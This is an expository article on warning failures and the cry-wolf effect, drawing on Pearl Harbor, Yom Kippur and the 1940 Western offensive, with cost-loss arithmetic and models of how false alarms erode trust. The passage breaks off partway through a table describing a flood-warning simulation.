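# Warning failures and the cry-wolf effect: how costly false alarms delay action on real threats

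## What a warning is and how it can fail

A warning failure happens when people have evidence that a harm is coming and some means of preventing or reducing it, but act too late or not at all. Surprise attacks are the classic examples, but warning failures have also occurred with storms, floods and epidemics. Scholars have proposed many causes, including limited intelligence, rivalry between services, enemy deception and leaders who did not want to listen. Another proposed cause is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to a warning because earlier ones were false alarms. The name comes from Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped coming when he shouted. Besides making government leaders doubt later warnings, false alarms could make them hesitate to take another precaution after a needless one wasted money or hurt their reputation. How often this has happened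 is disputed, and historians disagree even about the best-known case.

Four episodes of the twentieth century carry much of the argument:

- 22 June 1941: Germany invades the Soviet Union.
- 7 December 1941: Japan attacks the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, in Hawaii.
- 6 October 1973: Egypt and Syria attack Israel, and the Yom Kippur War begins.
- November 1983: NATO, the Western military alliance, holds Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons.

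### What counts as a warning

In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) reviewed the American literature and found that specialists define "warning" in several competing ways. A 1979 directive on US intelligence applied the term to all the measures and information that agencies use to try to prevent the president and the armed forces from being surprised. The Defense Department uses it to mean a message to a decision-maker. Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst whose Cold War handbook is still a standard work, thought of warning as a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late.

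For studying failure, the most useful definition of a warning is a narrow one, a judgement, passed to someone who can act, that a specified harm has become more likely. A worried analyst who tells nobody has not warned anyone. Grabo held the same view, and Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, quotes her axiom that warning does not exist until it reaches the policymaker and he knows he has received it.

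Most writers think that a warning succeeds only if it persuades someone to act to prevent the harm. The handbook of the US Defense Warning Network counts a warning as successful if it enables a decision, even a decision to do nothing. Henry Kissinger reputedly told the intelligence agencies, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Leaving persuasion out of the definition is useful in practice because it separates the analyst's mistakes from the leader's.

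### Five steps from evidence to action

A warning has to pass through several people. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses a four-part chain from the strategist Thomas Mahnken, which runs from collecting information to acting on it. If we separate delivering the warning from the leader's decision, the chain has five steps: collection, analysis, communication, decision and response.

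A hypothetical case shows how each can fail. Arland and Borland face each other across a river. Borland plans to attack at dawn on Thursday, and on Sunday night its engineers bring pontoon bridges to the riverbank. Arland's reservists need three days to reach the front.

- **Collection.** Fog keeps Arland's patrol aircraft on the ground, and nobody sees the pontoons.
- **Analysis.** The aircraft fly and photograph the pontoons. But the river floods every spring and Borland's army always helps the villages, so an analyst files the pictures under flood relief.
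- **Communication.** The analyst recognizes the danger and writes a clear report. To protect a source, her superiors restrict it to six readers, and the defence minister is not one of them.
- **Decision.** The minister reads the report on Monday morning and finds it plausible. A call-up would empty the factories, so she asks for better proof by Wednesday.
- **Response.** She orders the call-up on Monday, and the reservists go to the wrong crossing.

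Arland is unready on Thursday in every version, so an inquiry that looked only at the result could not tell which step had failed. But the remedies differ. For example, more aircraft would not have helped in the version where the minister already had the report.

The minister could also have ordered an alert, a cheaper step that raises readiness without calling up reserves. Calling them up would have been a precautionary mobilization, which commits people and resources at real cost before it is certain that the threat will arrive.

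### The four outcomes

Setting aside what anyone did about it, a warning can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one.

| | The harm was coming | The harm was not coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone issued a warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Nobody issued a warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

"Coming" here means the harm would have arrived if nobody had taken precautions. A hit can still end in disaster, as it does when the minister waits for Wednesday. Scoring also depends on how specific the warning was. If Arland's analysts had predicted an attack in the north and Borland had crossed in the south, one reviewer might record a hit and another a miss.

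The harder problem is telling a hit from a false alarm in the top row. Suppose Arland mobilizes and Borland stays at home. The sight of the reserves may have made Borland give up, in which case the warning was a hit and the threat was averted. Or the pontoons may really have been for the floods, in which case it was a false alarm. The two cases look the same to Arland. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) cites the American warning official Mary McCarthy for the paradox that most successful warnings appear to be false alarms.

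### Indicators, signals and noise

Analysts seldom observe a decision to attack, so they watch for indicators, which are observable events that they expect to precede the harm. In *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, the CIA's Thomas Patton described an early version of this work, which he called "indications intelligence", and explained that ordinary intelligence reporting had not served to detect a Communist intention to start a war. The method begins with a description of normal conditions so that analysts can notice departures from them.

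Proctor found that lists of what makes a good indicator largely agree that it should be timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Borland's pontoons do well on some of these, since they are easy to photograph and an army needs them to cross a river, but badly on uniqueness, because they turn up every spring.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described that weakness in her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, which separated signals from noise. A signal is evidence that points to the coming harm, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or contradictory material around it. In passages that Zarate and Sokolski (2009) reproduce in *Nuclear Heuristics*, she argued that the Americans had enough relevant material in 1941 but too much noise. Messages that later looked like plain announcements of an air raid were ambiguous at the time, and good evidence supported each of the wrong readings. People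 who know about the attack can disregard the noise, so they find it hard to understand how others interpreted the same messages beforehand.

Collecting more information therefore does not reliably help, because every new source also brings in noise. What analysts notice depends heavily on what they expect. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling thought that reading the signals unskillfully was less dangerous than "a poverty of expectations", a routine preoccupation with dangers that are familiar rather than likely.

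### Capabilities and intentions

Military analysts usually treat a threat as a capability combined with a hostile intention. Arland can count the army and bridges that give Borland its capability, but Borland's intention is in the minds of a few people, who may not have decided what to do. In 1992, an American task force on warning stressed that intelligence cannot easily anticipate a decision that a foreign leader has not yet made. Grabo thought that warning had failed more often from a lack of political understanding than from a lack of military evidence, though she added that nearly all Western states had at some time grossly misjudged capabilities too.

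According to Proctor, both Grabo and the strategist Michael Handel concluded that it is safer to plan for what an enemy can do than for what it seems to want. Planning this way reduces surprise, but it is expensive. If Borland were able to cross the river every day for ten years, an Arland that mobilized against that capability alone would have to keep its reservists on duty the whole time.

### Strategic and tactical warning

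Strategic warning is the judgement that an adversary will probably attack, delivered early enough for national leaders to change policy or prepare their forces. Tactical warning concerns the time, place and manner of an attack that is imminent or under way. Usage varies considerably. Proctor found writers who put strategic warning months or years ahead and tactical warning days or weeks ahead, and others who distinguished the two by the breadth of the threat or the seniority of the recipient.

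A country can correctly expect an attack and still have no immediate warning of it. In *Strategic Warning*, Grabo gives the example of the Japanese army in Manchuria, which watched Soviet forces build up for seven months before August 1945. The Japanese correctly judged that the Soviet Union would attack and that it would be ready at any time after 1 August. The attack came around midnight on 8 August, without immediate warning.

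The whole sequence of warnings worked before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American and British intelligence services warned their governments about three months ahead. Russian forces then moved towards the border in large numbers, a middle stage that Copple calls operational warning. On 19 February, days before the first bombardment, the Russians were setting up field hospitals near the border, which she counts as tactical warning.

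### Why leaders wait for certainty, and why it comes late

Leaders would prefer to act only on an unambiguous warning, one that leaves no reasonable doubt that an attack is coming. Copple attended a planning session where American officers tried to define the term, and after more than 90 minutes they disagreed more than when they began. Yet she found that US planners below the most senior ranks commonly believe such a warning will always arrive in time for final preparations. She thinks these planners confuse the label with certainty. Analysts apply it to judgements they hold with high confidence, which are still only probable.

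The belief also assumes that the signs of an attack become clearer as it approaches. Grabo argued from the history of warfare that they often become less clear. Large movements of troops and supplies, the preparations that outsiders can see best, may begin weeks or months ahead. Once they are complete, little remains except staff conferences, the issue of ammunition and the final order. An army can hide all of these, so an observer may even notice a lull before the attack.

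Attack dates are even less reliable, because a commander can change them at a few hours' notice. Grabo cites a study of 162 operations with a planned date of attack. About 44 per cent started late, 5 per cent started early and 51 per cent started on time. A spy who copied the original order would have reported the wrong date about half the time.

American intelligence made this mistake in 1968. By 1 August, Soviet and allied forces had largely completed their deployment around Czechoslovakia, and US analysts reported that the forces were ready to invade. Moscow then reached a political agreement with the Czechoslovak government. Attention slackened, although the build-up continued, and the analysts put off judging whether an invasion would come, apparently expecting more specific evidence if it did. The troops crossed the border on the night of 20 August. Grabo concluded that strategic warning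 should forecast a probable attack and leave the timing open.

Meanwhile, the choices run out because Arland's minister needs three days to bring up her reserves, and proof that arrives on Wednesday comes too late for that. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* similarly treats the analyst's problem as a choice between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more while the situation changes. Waiting makes sense only if better evidence is likely to come while there is still time to use it. In a passage reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling listed among the sources of surprise the human failure to act until certain that the moment has come, by which time it is "usually too late".

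Copple recommends that governments expect warnings to be ambiguous and respond to an adversary's posture and readiness. In her two main cases, Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War, the adversary did attack. These cases support her claim that governments should not wait for certainty before acting, but they cannot show how often equally ambiguous evidence was followed by no attack. A government that followed her advice would be caught unprepared less often but would respond to more false alarms.

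### Degrees of failure

Ikani argues that judging a warning simply as a success or a failure, as inquiries after a disaster tend to do, hides where things went wrong and can lead reformers to fix the wrong fault. She instead grades a warning on three dimensions, each with five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure and complete failure. The analytical dimension, which includes both collection and analysis, covers how accurately and how early analysts understood the threat. The process dimension covers communication. The political dimension covers whether leaders took the warning seriously and considered acting on it. She examined three cases, using 23 public records and other published material.

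| Case in Ikani | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success or failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea, 2014 (warnings within the EU) | Moderate success or failure | Near success | Significant failure |

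A single verdict on the American case would hide where the warning failed. US agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers had entered the network of the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the Democratic Party, so better detection would have changed little. That September an FBI agent called the committee to warn it, and the switchboard put him through to the general help desk. An employee who later spoke to him doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, a month before WikiLeaks published some 20,000 of its emails.

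The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their EU colleagues about Crimea repeatedly and in the right forum, but the warnings were poorly received for political reasons. Ikani attributes this to economic ties with Russia, the ministers' reputation as hawks and, in part, a cry-wolf effect.

Ikani's grades are judgements, and another reader of the same records might grade a case one step higher or lower. The grades also depend on who received the warning. Ikani rates the American warning of 2022 about Ukraine a success because the US government accepted it in time to consider its options, even though Russia invaded anyway. The French and German governments also heard the warning but remained unconvinced. All three of her worked cases are harms that happened, so the scale has not been tested on a false alarm. A false alarm that moved quickly up the hierarchy and that leaders took seriously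 would score well on two of the three dimensions.

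## When a costly precaution is worth taking

Arland's minister was wrong to wait until Wednesday only if calling up the reserves on Monday was worth the cost, given the odds at the time. For such choices, meteorologists have long used the simple cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the harm is coming, and completely prevents a loss of L. Let p be the probability that the harm is coming.

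| | The harm was coming | The harm was not coming | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the precaution** | C | C | C |
| **Do nothing** | L | 0 | pL |

Taking the precaution is cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than the action threshold, C/L. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, gave the example of a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. If the evacuation costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, she should order it whenever the chance of the hurricane exceeds 10 per cent.

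Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 pay $60 to answer the boy's shout, and a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The action threshold is therefore 10 per cent. A boy who shouted whenever he thought a wolf more likely than that might raise a false alarm as often as nine times in ten, and the villagers would still do well to come. In the fable they gave up after two or three. (If people do stop responding after false alarms, the best threshold for issuing a warning can be well above C/L.)

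### What the rule assumes

Someone has to put a number on L, including the human suffering that Palmer and Richardson count in it. If an invasion could destroy the country, L may be so large that almost any probability exceeds C/L, and the rule would then keep the army mobilized forever.

The probability also has to be well calibrated, meaning that harms given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) notes this condition when applying the rule to icy roads, and it reports the value of its forecasts over a range of cost-loss ratios instead of recommending a single threshold. Calibration is harder to check for forecasts of surprise attack than for forecasts of road icing, because wars are much rarer than cold nights.

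The rule treats a sure cost of 10 as equal to a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, although many people would pay extra to avoid the gamble. It also assumes that the precaution doesn't change the probability p. That is reasonable for a hurricane, but mobilizing an army may deter an enemy or frighten it into attacking.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each month that Borland will attack. Arland's warning system raises an alarm in 90 per cent of the months when an attack is coming, which is its hit rate, and in 10 per cent of the months when none is coming, which is its false alarm rate. (The false alarm *rate* is a share of quiet months, and the false alarm *ratio* is a share of alarms. Writers often mix them up, and Roulston and Smith use "rate" for the ratio.)

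Over 1,000 months, Borland would plan 20 attacks and the system would catch 18 of them. It would also raise 98 false alarms in the 980 quiet months. So 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 15.5 per cent, would be correct. False alarms would come about 1.2 times a year, and correct ones about once every four and a half years.

If C/L is 2 per cent, Arland should still mobilize at every alarm, because the 15.5 per cent chance that an alarm is real is far above the threshold. If L is 100 and C is 2, never mobilizing costs Arland 2 a month on average, and so does mobilizing every month. Mobilizing only on an alarm costs about 0.43, including the losses from attacks that the system misses. Palmer and Richardson describe a scale on which a forecast scores 0 if it is no better than acting on the base rate alone (the ordinary frequency of the harm) and 1 if it is as good as a perfect forecast. Arland's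 system scores 0.8, even though about 84 per cent of its alarms are false.

The same alarm is useless to some people. In a month without an alarm, the chance of attack is about 0.2 per cent, so a precaution with a C/L below that is always worth taking. One with a C/L above 15.5 per cent is not worth taking even when the alarm sounds. Palmer and Richardson found similar limits in European rain forecasts for the summer of 2014. A single forecast of whether more than 5 millimetres would fall was no more useful than the base rate to users with a very high or very low C/L. A set of forecasts that gave a probability helped a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold.

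The result also depends on the base rate. If the monthly chance of attack were 0.2 per cent, the same alarm would imply only a 1.8 per cent chance of attack, so mobilizing at a C/L of 2 per cent would not quite be worthwhile. Nobody knows the base rate of a surprise attack that precisely, so reasonable ministers could disagree about whether to respond.

Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973, argued against alarms with a riddle, which Azar Gat retells in *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024), published by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. A red parrot predicts war every day and a blue parrot predicts peace every day. After thousands of days, the blue parrot has always been right. Which would you believe? Neither, because each makes the same forecast whatever the enemy is doing. The red parrot has a hit rate of 100 per cent and a false alarm rate of 100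 per cent, so its warning does not change the probability of war. Arland's system is also wrong most of the times it predicts war, but its alarms raise the estimated probability of an attack nearly eightfold. A leader cannot tell from a long run of false alarms whether a source's warnings are informative.

### Partial steps

Leaders can often do something between nothing and everything. Suppose an alert costs c and prevents a fraction r of the loss. Its average cost is c + (1 − r)pL, since part of the loss still gets through. Comparing that with the other two choices gives two thresholds:

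- The alert beats doing nothing when p is greater than c/(rL).
- Full mobilization beats the alert when p is greater than (C − c)/((1 − r)L).

If mobilization is more expensive than before, with C = 10 and L = 100, and an alert costs 2 and prevents 60 per cent of the loss, the thresholds are 3.3 per cent for an alert and 20 per cent for mobilization.

| Chance of attack | Do nothing | Alert | Mobilize | Cheapest |
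|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2.8 | 10 | Do nothing |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 10 | Alert |
| 15.5% | 15.5 | 8.2 | 10 | Alert |
| 30% | 30 | 14 | 10 | Mobilize |

Without the alert, the minister could only do nothing or mobilize, with 10 per cent as the threshold for mobilizing. With it, she can act on much weaker evidence and keep mobilization for stronger evidence. But the alert is worth using only if r, the share of the loss it prevents, is greater than c/C, its cost as a share of the cost of mobilization. Here it prevents 60 per cent of the loss at 20 per cent of the cost. If it prevented only 15 per cent of the loss, it would never be the cheapest choice.

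It is easy to misjudge r. On 5 October 1973, the day before the Yom Kippur War, the Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines but did not call up the reserves. Shmuel Even argues in INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (2019) that Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, misjudged the risk that the regular army would struggle to hold until the reserves arrived. In the example above, if the alert prevented 30 per cent of the loss instead of 60, the threshold for full mobilization would drop from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent, and an alarm that meant a 15.5 per cent chance of attack would justify it.

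Israel took only partial precautions in 1973, but Gat credits two of them with saving the Golan Heights, on the Syrian front. Israel had moved a reserve brigade's base forward earlier in the year, and it had sent an armoured brigade to the Golan, which raised the number of tanks there from 77 to 177.

### An attacker who can wait

The rule treats C as a single payment, but a mobilization costs more every day it lasts. Israel faces threats from several directions. Its reserves make up most of its army, and Gat points out that it cannot keep them mobilized for long. An attacker, unlike a storm, can wait until the reservists go home. Grabo noted that some commanders had changed the date of an attack simply because they believed the enemy had learned it.

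Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on Western Europe 29 times between November 1939 and May 1940, and a German intelligence officer, Hans Oster, told the Dutch about nearly every date. If the Dutch had mobilized afresh for all thirty dates, they would have incurred C thirty times to prevent L once. That would have been worthwhile only if C/L was below about 3.3 per cent. Even that threshold is generous, because it assumes that mobilizing would have stopped the Germans. The Belgians put their forces on general alert, and Germany still overran them.

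Gat lists thirteen twentieth-century attempts to start or enter a war with a surprise attack, and finds that all of them achieved surprise. He considers the objection that attackers wait until the defender is unready, and replies that an unbroken record is still astonishing. But if attackers go ahead only when the defender looks unready, an unbroken record is roughly what we should expect, because the list would leave out any attacker who gave up after seeing the defender's reserves arrive.

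A precaution that delays an attack can be worth its cost. In *Color Bind*, a study of American terrorism alerts, Shapiro and Cohen (2007) note that delay gives the police more time to find the people planning the attack. The simple form of the cost-loss rule omits both this benefit and the risk that the attack will come after the defender has run out of money or patience.

### Waiting for better evidence

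The defender can also wait. Suppose the chance of attack is 15 per cent, calling up the reserves now costs 10 (C), L is 100, and there is no partial step. By Wednesday the minister will know for certain whether Borland will attack.

If a call-up on Wednesday would prevent the whole loss, waiting costs 1.5 on average, because she pays for mobilization only when the attack is real. If it would prevent half the loss, waiting costs 9, which is slightly better than acting now. But if the reservists would arrive after the battle, as Arland's would, a call-up on Wednesday would prevent none of the loss, and waiting costs 15.

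These figures make waiting look better than it is, because Wednesday's evidence is seldom conclusive. According to a 1966 US national estimate that Grabo quotes, intelligence would probably not give warning of a Soviet intention to attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all. A few hours might be enough to get aircraft off the ground, but not to call up reserves.

Partial steps can also shorten the time a full response needs. If opening the depots and calling up the drivers on Monday cut the time the reservists need from three days to one, the minister could wait for Wednesday's evidence and still have time to act. A cheap measure might be worth taking for the time it saves, even if it prevented none of the loss by itself.

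### Unequal blame

So far C and L have been costs to the country, but the decision can also affect the minister's career. A former US defence intelligence officer argued in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that a leader who acts on a warning that turns out to be wrong is visibly and individually blamed, while blame for failing to prevent a real harm is spread over predecessors, colleagues and institutions. This is an opinion based on experience, and the officer does not measure the difference.

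Suppose the minister takes all the blame for a needless call-up but only a third of the blame for an unprevented attack. Under the cost-loss rule, her personal threshold for mobilizing is then three times the country's. With C = 10 and L = 100, the country would prefer mobilization when the probability of attack is above 10 per cent, but she would prefer it only above 30 per cent. Between those probabilities, she could wait even if she understood the warning perfectly.

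Some evidence suggests that voters give little credit for precautions. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. One possible explanation they give is that voters cannot see how bad the disaster would have been without the spending. Another is that the benefit may arrive after the president has left office.

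Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not care about prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities of Americans supported spending more on it, even if that meant less relief or higher taxes, and respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Actual ballot measures on prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would reward prevention if they heard about it, but that relief gets the news coverage.

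The two findings are compatible, since Healy and Malhotra studied votes after spending that many people may never have noticed, while the survey respondents knew what the candidates had done. Neither study closely matches a mobilization, though. The minister's difficulty is that the public notices when reservists leave their jobs but cannot see a war that never happened.

Fear of blame can also push leaders into precautions that the odds do not justify. *A Policy Maker's Dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) found that drawing people's attention to how likely a terrorist attack had been did not change how much they blamed officials. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to guard against the attacks that would most outrage the public, even if others are more likely.

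### Graded alerts

A government can agree in advance on a series of partial steps, so that a leader facing weak evidence can order less than a full mobilization. For example, the US armed forces use DEFCON, a scale of five readiness levels. Schneier explains in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* that military units have specific actions to perform every time the level changes.

Cheaper precautions reduce the visible waste from false alarms. In the example where an alert costs 2 and mobilization 10, answering every alarm with an alert cuts the average yearly cost of false alarms from about 11.8 to 2.4. But an alert stops only part of an attack, and the remaining damage averages 8.6 a year. The alert is still the better choice when an alarm has a 15.5 per cent chance of being real. At 30 per cent, mobilization is better, but a minister who fears ridicule for another false alarm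 could stay on alert and still appear to have acted.

The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced in 2002 are an example of a graded warning system that worked badly. They had five levels, from green to red, but unlike DEFCON they did not come with a fixed set of actions. Shapiro and Cohen report that participants in large national exercises in 2003 and 2005 were unsure which protective measures each agency should take at red. By contrast, France's Vigipirate system requires particular measures at each level, such as replacing rubbish bins with plastic bags.

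The American alerts were also too broad. The federal government could not order states and private companies to protect themselves, so it had to convince them that protection was worth the cost. Suppose an alert means a 15 per cent chance of an attack on one of 1,000 equally likely targets. Each owner faces a 0.015 per cent chance, so extra guards are worthwhile only if they cost less than that fraction of the loss from an attack. If the alert names five targets, the chance for each rises to 3 per cent. In August 2004 the government limited an alert to the financial sector in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington. But terrorists can respond to a narrow alert by changing targets. The group that bombed Bali in 2002 first considered the US embassy in Jakarta, found it well protected and chose an easier target.

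A graded alert system is useful only if the level comes down again. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Current Threat Level*, the American terrorism alert level changed 17 times in eight years but never fell to blue or green, the two lowest. A yellow alert that never lifted gave police chiefs no useful information.

In 2009 the Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force, which the government had asked to review the alerts, judged the planning more favourably. It called the detailed measures that agencies, police forces and companies had prepared for each alert level a significant success, but thought that overly broad alerts cost too much money and bred scepticism. Shapiro and Cohen had wanted the federal government to negotiate those measures with states and companies beforehand, so that everyone knew what an alert would require and had some reason to trust it. Negotiating in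 advance seems the most useful remedy for a minister too, because it settles c and forces someone to estimate r before the crisis begins.

Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* reported that the task force also proposed lowering a raised alert within 15 days unless credible intelligence supported keeping it. This would limit the cost of each alert, but an attacker who knew the rule could wait for the alert to be lowered.

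## How a false alarm weakens the next warning

Suppose that Arland's minister calls up the reserves after a warning in April, and no attack comes. In May an analyst warns her again, and this time she waits. Her delay is a cry-wolf effect if she would have acted on the same evidence without the false alarm in April, but not if she waits because the new evidence is weaker.

False alarms can make people slower to respond to the next warning. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, an American town where the emergency sirens had gone off falsely eight times. A resident would now wait and check before leaving.

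### Five ways it can happen

| Mechanism | What the false alarm changes | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the warner | How reliable the minister thinks the analyst is | She believes the same news from someone else |
| Doubt about the threat | How likely she thinks Borland is to attack at all | She disbelieves everyone who warns of Borland, but trusts the analyst about other countries |
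| Habituation | How much attention she pays to warnings | She reacts more strongly to a warning in an unfamiliar form |
| Exhausted money or patience | What another precaution would cost her | She believes the warning but will pay only for something cheap |
| Prestige of the sceptic | Whose advice she follows | She responds normally again once the sceptic has left |

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described laboratory experiments on the "false alarm effect". People faced the threat of a shock and received three successive warnings over three minutes. They could protect themselves at any point before the shock, and most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. If leaders behave similarly, a false alarm that makes them ignore the first warning may do lasting damage, because few will reconsider at the second or third. But a minister deciding whether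 to empty the factories may respond differently, because he or she has more at stake than a volunteer and more advisers.

People can become habituated to warnings even when the warnings aren't false. Mackie (2013), in *Warning Fatigue*, surveyed Australians in bushfire-prone areas, where people hear warnings every year but a major disaster comes only once every ten or twenty. She identified five components of warning fatigue: trust and credibility, over-warning, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness. Her results suggested that winter media stories could leave people tired of the subject before the season's first official warning. Helplessness differs from the other components because someone can believe a warning completely and still do nothing if no precaution seems likely to help.

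A false alarm can use up money and patience without reducing trust in warnings. Suppose the minister's first call-up costs 3 and would prevent a loss of 100, so she acts when the chance of attack is above 3 per cent. If employers and reservists are then so impatient that a second call-up would cost 5, her threshold rises to 5 per cent, and she would ignore a 4 per cent chance of attack that she would have acted on before. A call-up that successfully deterred Borland would have used up the same money and patience. Mazur, whose book examines 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, notes that acting on a false warning wastes money and reduces regulators' credibility, which leaves them less able to deal with the next risks.

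Finally, a false alarm can give more influence to the people around the leader who dismissed it. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a retelling of the fable posted on an online forum, the villagers who stayed in bed during a false alarm "felt smug". A colleague who told the minister not to mobilize in April can also expect more influence in May, as Zeira is said to have gained after the alert of May 1973. But being right about one false alarm is poor evidence of good judgement. When an alarm has a 15.5 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier example, anyone who dismisses it will be right about 84 per cent of the time without knowing anything about Borland.

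### Grabo's "cry-wolf syndrome"

In military intelligence, warnings often look false because the enemy has changed the date of an attack. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) describes a "cry-wolf syndrome" in which the more seemingly false warnings a service has issued, the more likely leaders are to doubt or ignore the final, valid one. Good intelligence can make the problem worse, because analysts who notice preparations early will warn early, and nothing may happen for months if the enemy is preparing at leisure or still hopes to win by negotiation.

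Her main example is Hitler's much-postponed attack on Western Europe in 1940. The repeated warnings were valid when issued, she wrote, but they bred disbelief, and both the French and the Dutch failed to alert their forces for the attack of 10 May. The earlier warnings that named a date were wrong about the date but right about Hitler's intention, so the Dutch should have learned to distrust the dates. Grabo covers the case in a few sentences and does not consider what else might have slowed the defenders, so we cannot tell from her account how much the earlier warnings mattered.

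She saw a related mistake in Korea in 1950. As American and other UN troops advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, China delayed its counteroffensive, and the delay encouraged the belief that the Chinese would not attack at all.

Grabo concluded that intelligence services cannot hold back a warning just because the enemy might delay. But she also rejected always reporting the worst case, because that would destroy their credibility. She made an exception for dangers so great that even a low probability calls for action, such as evidence that terrorists had a nuclear weapon and were preparing to use it in an American city. An analyst who followed this advice would sometimes have to issue warnings that would probably prove false, and would need leaders who understood why.

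### When a weaker response is rational

Whether the minister is wrong to respond less depends on what she already knows about the analyst. Suppose the analyst is new, and the minister thinks a good warner and a useless one are equally likely. A good warner matches the warning system in the earlier example, with a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. A useless warner raises the alarm in half of all months, whatever Borland is doing. The chance of attack in any month is again 2 per cent, and the minister's threshold for acting is 3 per cent.

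Averaging the two possibilities, she should expect an alarm in 70 per cent of attack months and 30 per cent of quiet ones. Over 1,000 months, that would mean 14 correct alarms and 294 false ones. After the first alarm, the chance of attack is therefore 4.5 per cent (14 out of 308), and she mobilizes.

No attack comes. A useless analyst is five times as likely as a good one to raise an alarm in a quiet month, so the odds that this analyst is good fall from 1:1 to 1:5, a probability of about 17 per cent. The minister should now expect an alarm in about 57 per cent of attack months and 43 per cent of quiet ones. When the next alarm comes, it implies only a 2.6 per cent chance of attack, so she does nothing.

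| What the minister has seen | Chance that the analyst is good | Chance of attack if an alarm comes now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 4.5% |
| One false alarm | 17% | 2.6% |
| Two false alarms | 4% | 2.1% |
| One false alarm, then three quiet months with no alarm | 54% | 4.9% |

Her weaker response is rational but can still end in disaster. If the analyst is in fact good, the chance of attack after the second alarm is 15.5 per cent, far above her threshold.

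The last row shows that an analyst can regain trust by staying silent when there is no threat. A good warner is silent in 90 per cent of quiet months and a useless one in only 50 per cent, so three correct silences more than make up for one false alarm. A minister who remembers the expensive call-up but not the correct silences will trust the analyst too little.

If she already knows from long experience that the analyst is good, the false alarm should not change her mind. Even good analysts raise false alarms, and the next alarm still implies a 15.5 per cent chance of attack. Responding less to it would be a mistake unless another call-up had become more expensive.

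The reason for the false alarm also matters. If any competent analyst would have raised the alarm on the evidence available in April, the minister has learned little about this analyst. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) distinguishes a single false alarm from repeated ones, and reports that people who understand the cause usually respond just as well to the next warning. And if the call-up deterred Borland, the minister is trusting the analyst less because of a warning that worked.

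A false alarm is much weaker evidence about the threat. Suppose the minister knows that the analyst is good but doesn't know whether Borland is hostile or harmless. The two are equally likely, and a hostile Borland has a 4 per cent chance of attacking each month. After a month without an attack, the chance that Borland is hostile falls from 50 to 49 per cent, whether or not the analyst raised an alarm. The next alarm then implies a 15.2 per cent chance of attack instead of 15.5, so a minister who concludes from one false alarm that Borland is harmless has overreacted.

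People can also respond badly even when they know how reliable an alarm is. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation involving 138 students, Bliss (1993) examined probability matching, the habit of answering alarms about as often as they turn out to be true. If a call-up costs 2 and prevents a loss of 100, a minister who responded to a random 15.5 per cent of the good analyst's alarms would lose about 1.76 a month on average, compared with 0.43 if she responded to them all.

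### A model of floods and trust

*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) simulates a town whose trust in flood warnings rises and falls with the forecasters' record. Each year, forecasters estimate the probability that the year's peak river flow will overtop the levees, and they issue a warning if that probability is high enough.

Trust is a number between 0 and 1. It rises after a hit, falls after a miss or a false alarm and stays the same when forecasters correctly issue no warning. The town's memory of past floods is also a number between 0 and 1, which rises with the damage from each flood and fades in years without one. Preparedness is a weighted sum of the two:

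Preparedness = γ × memory + (1 − γ) × trust

When a flood comes after a warning, the share of the damage that remains is 0.2 raised to the power of preparedness. A fully prepared town therefore suffers 20 per cent of the damage, and a completely unprepared one suffers all of it. The main demonstration used these values:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
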